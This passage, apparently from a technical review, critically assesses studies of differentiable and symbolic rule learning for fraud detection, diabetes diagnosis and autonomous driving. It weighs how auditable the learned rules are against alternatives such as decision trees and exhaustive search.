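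The other condition, external_dest, is more worrying. Wolfson and Acar created it while dealing with missing balances, and it marks payments after which the recipient's balance appears as zero. In a simulator, that zero could be a side effect of how the software records fraudulent payments. If so, the rule relies on a by-product of the fraud label rather than a sign of fraud, and it would fail at a real bank. An auditor would have to ask the simulator's designers whether this is the case.

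The learned rule also depended on the sample. With 100 frauds, 100 legitimate payments and the decision tree's cut-offs, the system learned this instead:

```
fraud(X) ← external_dest(X), amount_above_1.297(X)
```

The number means 1.297 standard deviations above the average, not a sum of money, because the researchers had rescaled the amounts. This rule caught 8 of the 100 frauds in the training data and 17.6 percent of those in the test data. A better rule could probably have been found, since the system produced one that caught 43 of 100 with other settings. Wolfson and Acar report no repeated runs from different random starts, so the stability of either rule is unknown.

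A small artificial test had already shown how much the settings matter. The correct rule had four conditions, A, B, C and D. With two inference steps the system left out B, with three it left out A, and with five it found all four. With ten steps it printed a program containing these two rules:

```
target(X) ← pred1(X), b(X)
pred1(X) ← target(X)
```

The rules derive nothing when run as logic, because each predicate can be derived only after the other. Wolfson and Acar then fixed this case by blocking circular definitions of the target, but they warn that other predicates could still depend on each other circularly.

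Their experiments with linked payments make better use of first-order logic. From 36 facts and 26 labelled examples, all artificial, the system took about 23 minutes to learn

```
fraud_chain(X,Y) ← fraud(Z,X), transaction(X,Y)
```

An ordinary decision tree that classifies each payment separately cannot express this connection. But if X receives stolen money and then pays the rent, the rule puts the landlord in a chain of fraud. An investigator could use the rule to choose which accounts to examine, but a bank that used it to freeze accounts would harm innocent people. The rule also works only if somebody has already identified the first fraud.

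Wolfson and Acar conclude that the method seems insufficient for real-world use, mainly because it needs other models to prepare its inputs and uses a lot of memory. They expect people with some training in logic programming to be able to read the rules, but they leave testing this to future research.

### Diagnosis

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used real medical records. Their data cover 768 women of the Pima people, a Native American group with high rates of diabetes. They used logical neural networks, in which people write the rules and training adjusts the weights and cut-offs. One of their five models has this structure:

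```
diabetes(X) ← high_glucose(X), high_insulin(X),
              high_bmi(X), many_pregnancies(X)
diabetes(X) ← family_history(X), high_insulin(X)
```

Training did not choose any of these conditions, so the study shows little about whether gradient descent finds good rules. It does show that plausible rules can miss most cases, since another of the five models required family history, high insulin and age together and found only 2 of the 55 women with diabetes in the test set.

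The model printed above correctly diagnosed 80.5 percent of the 154 test patients, compared with 77.0 percent for a random forest, the best of the standard methods in the study. The difference amounts to five or six women, and with so few patients, chance alone could move the accuracy by about six percentage points in either direction. The two figures may also not be directly comparable. Each logical model's accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct diagnoses out of 154, but the standard methods' accuracies don't, so they are probably averages over several splits of the data. Lu and colleagues also highlight the two of their five models that did best on these same test patients, which inflates those models' reported accuracy.

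A doctor would care more about the errors. The model made only 4 false alarms but missed 26 of the 55 women with diabetes.

The cut-offs are softer than the rules suggest. For a measurement f and a cut-off θ, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the model calculates

$$f \cdot \sigma(f-\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, a glucose value of 0.49 scores 0.24 and a value of 0.51 scores 0.26. Someone who reads "glucose above the cut-off" will expect the condition to switch on at 0.5, but the score barely changes there. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often the rules, applied as ordinary logic, give the same result as the model.

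Some glucose, blood pressure and body mass values in the dataset are zero, which is impossible in a living patient, so zero evidently means "not measured". Both rules above require high insulin, so, read as logic, neither can ever give a positive diagnosis for a woman whose insulin was not measured. An auditor should ask how the model treats such patients, since a clinic will have many of them. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) address this kind of problem with network terms that account for unobserved data, and report relevant rules on medical and industrial tables.

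Lu and colleagues describe the learned cut-offs as consistent with clinical knowledge, but they did not ask doctors to assess the rules independently. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) makes a similar comparison on heart disease records from Cleveland. In the run the paper highlights, the network relied on the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray test, which doctors already knew to be a strong predictor. The paper presents this as a check on the method, not a medical discovery, but the check is weak because almost any competent method would find the dataset's best-known predictor.

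The paper obtained a formula that exactly matched its network in only one of its experiments, on MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about robots. The formula accepts a robot unless it has a certain body shape or jacket colour, and it is right for 97.2 percent of the test robots. The paper attributes the other 2.8 percent to deliberately wrong labels, but the puzzle's designers put those only in the training data. Their true rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and 12 of the 432 test robots (2.8 percent) qualify only that way. The paper therefore mistakes a missing part of the rule for noise. Doctors have no published answer to compare with, so they could easily make the same mistake about a group of unusual patients.

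Medicine often has accepted rules that a system can use instead of learning its own. *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework* describes models in which neural networks estimate the probability that a patient has each of three signs of Alzheimer's disease: amyloid, tau and nerve cell loss. The models combine these estimates using rules from an existing clinical framework. In one illustration, a patient with all three signs has a 0.95 probability of the disease. Doctors can debate the rules without looking at the software, so an auditor can concentrate on whether the networks detect the three signs correctly.

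### Driving and aviation

In their paper on ANDRE, Sharifi and colleagues name autonomous driving and aviation as safety-critical uses of ILP and cite one work for each. The aviation work, *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) by Acharya and colleagues, is a survey, and the driving work uses Popper, a symbolic ILP system, so neither trains rules by gradient descent. The ANDRE experiments cover only benchmarks, knowledge bases and artificial data.

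The driving study first appeared as a preprint, *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi and Fallah, 2023). Popper learned ten rules for motorway driving, each from about 1,000 situations that the researchers had constructed and labelled. For moves into the right-hand lane, they labelled 768 of 1,024 situations unsafe. This is exactly three-quarters, as the learned rule, "unsafe if there is a car on the right or no lane there", would give if every combination of the two conditions were equally common. Popper scored 100 percent on these examples, but this probably shows only that it recovered the policy the researchers used to label them.

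Sharifi and Fallah then put a virtual car into recorded traffic from German motorways. In 100 runs of 2.1 kilometres, the rules caused no collisions, while a neural network trained on more than 160,000 recorded decisions had 14. Zero collisions in 210 kilometres is still compatible with a true rate of about one every 70 kilometres. The study also lacks the most relevant baseline, rules handwritten by the people who labelled the examples.

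These are the three rules for the car's speed, with slightly simplified names:

```
reach_desired_speed ← not front_busy
reach_front_speed ← front_busy, front_distance_safe
brake ← front_busy, front_slower, not front_distance_safe
```

None of the three rules applies if another car cuts in too close at the same speed, because the road ahead is busy, the distance is unsafe and the car in front is not slower. The journal version, *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), treats speeds within 5 kilometres per hour of each other as equal, so the braking rule would also not apply to a car that is already too close and getting closer at 4 kilometres per hour. Sharifi and Fallah mention supplementary rules that connect the learned ones, and these may cover such cases. An auditor would need to see them, because the car's safety may depend on rules that were not learned from data.

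Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, tested a differentiable method in a more demanding simulation. It learned rules that score a car's possible paths 20 times a second and pick the best one. The rules use temporal logic, which adds operators for "always" and "eventually". For example, such rules can require the car to always stay within the comfort limits if the time to a possible collision is safe, which leaves it free to brake hard in an emergency.

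People designed the predicates, while training learned the cut-offs and the connections between predicates from real driving. The recordings contain only good driving, which creates a difficulty. Each condition has a score x between −1 (false) and 1 (true), "not" changes the sign, and "or" takes the larger score. The rule "comfortable or not comfortable" therefore scores

$$\max(x, -x) = |x|$$

This is never negative, so the rule would accept every path, including a dangerous one, and the recordings could not contradict it. Xiong and colleagues train with added penalties that narrow what the rules accept. An auditor needs to know how strong these penalties are because, without examples of bad driving, the penalties largely determine how strict the rules become.

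In simulation, the learned rules chose better paths than expert-written rules and a neural scoring model. However, the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of where every other car would go in the next four seconds. On a real road, the car would have to predict these movements, and a sound rule can still approve a dangerous path if the prediction is wrong.

The thesis *Autonomous Driving System Rule Learning Using Expert-Defined Causality* comes closest to a field trial. It reports 110 kilometres of tests in Waterloo, Canada, with a prototype rule engine in a car that could drive itself under some conditions. None of these studies reports routine use of a differentiable rule learner or an audit by outsiders. A company could use such a learner without publishing anything about it.

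### Learners whose output is already a program

Symbolic learners and decision trees need no separate rule extraction step, so an operator can deploy exactly what the auditor reads. The most direct comparison comes from the bird and space shuttle experiments of Baugh and colleagues, who tested neural DNF models against decision trees and FastLAS, a symbolic learner that they set to find the shortest rules.

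| Task | FastLAS | Neural DNF network | Rules extracted from it | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 bird species | perfect | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| 25 to 100 species | perfect | perfect | worse than network | perfect |
| 200 species | out of memory | perfect | worse than network | perfect |
| Shuttle reports, 3 to 22 anomalies | out of memory | F1 from 0.745 down to 0.094 | about the same as network | best |

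FastLAS failed because it first computes a set of candidate rules that is guaranteed to contain the best solution, and that set can become enormous. The smallest shuttle task has 59 attributes. If a rule can require, negate or ignore each one, there are 3⁵⁹ (about 10²⁸) possible rule bodies, which gradient descent does not have to list.

The neural DNF models finished every task, but their F1 of 0.094 on the full shuttle data is too low to be usable. The decision tree did much better but needed thousands of branches. Even when limited to a depth of 15, it had 2,810 branches and scored 0.565. Baugh and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted tree overfitted. It still did best on the test reports, but nobody could audit it by reading it.

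The perfect scores on birds came from a test set in which every bird had exactly the same attributes as the training birds of its species. Online crowd workers had described the photographs inconsistently, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same description. The task shows how the methods cope with many classes, but it provides very little evidence of how they would handle a patient who differs from all earlier ones.

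Where FastLAS worked, it was a better choice for an audit than the neural DNF models. Its rules were the shortest, and they assigned each bird exactly one species.

Some symbolic learners can now handle noisy data, although noise used to be the main argument against them. Later versions of Popper can accept some errors to get a shorter program, though Sharifi and Fallah still name noise as a weakness of Popper. ILASP3 handled wrong labels about as well as the original differentiable system. None of the fraud, diagnosis or driving studies compares a differentiable learner with a symbolic one that tolerates noise, and without that comparison an operator can't show that gradient descent was necessary.

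### When the extra auditing is worth it

The fraud study clearly did not need differentiable learning. If a bank has eight yes-or-no columns, a rule can use each column or its negation, which gives 16 rules with one condition, 112 with two and 448 with three. A computer can test all 576 on every one of the 6.3 million payments in minutes and report the best. The differentiable system could learn from at most 1,010 payments, was not guaranteed to find the best rule, and still depended on a decision tree for its cut-offs. Programs that search for the best short rule list or small tree apply the same principle to larger tables.

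If the decision depends on links between people or accounts, as in the chain of fraud, a table with one row per payment is not enough. Symbolic ILP systems can also learn rules about such links, so the operator should try one next. A differentiable learner is worth considering if the symbolic system runs out of memory, as FastLAS did. The choice of differentiable learner matters too, because neural DNF models can search huge numbers of possible rules, but the original differentiable ILP system ran out of memory on a table that a decision tree handled easily.

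The case for gradient descent is strongest with images and sensor signals, because training can then use errors in the final decision to correct both the rules and the network that supplies the facts. Here too, the rules don't have to be differentiable. Baugh and colleagues mention NSIL, which trains a neural network on raw data while FastLAS searches for the rules. Its rules need no rounding, although the network's predicates still need checking.

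*Explainable and Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Based on Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a realistic example, a system that detects eye damage from diabetes in eye scans. It puts a logic network on top of a deep network that reads the images. The deep network must first produce the table of facts, so the short exhaustive search that would suit the bank isn't possible.
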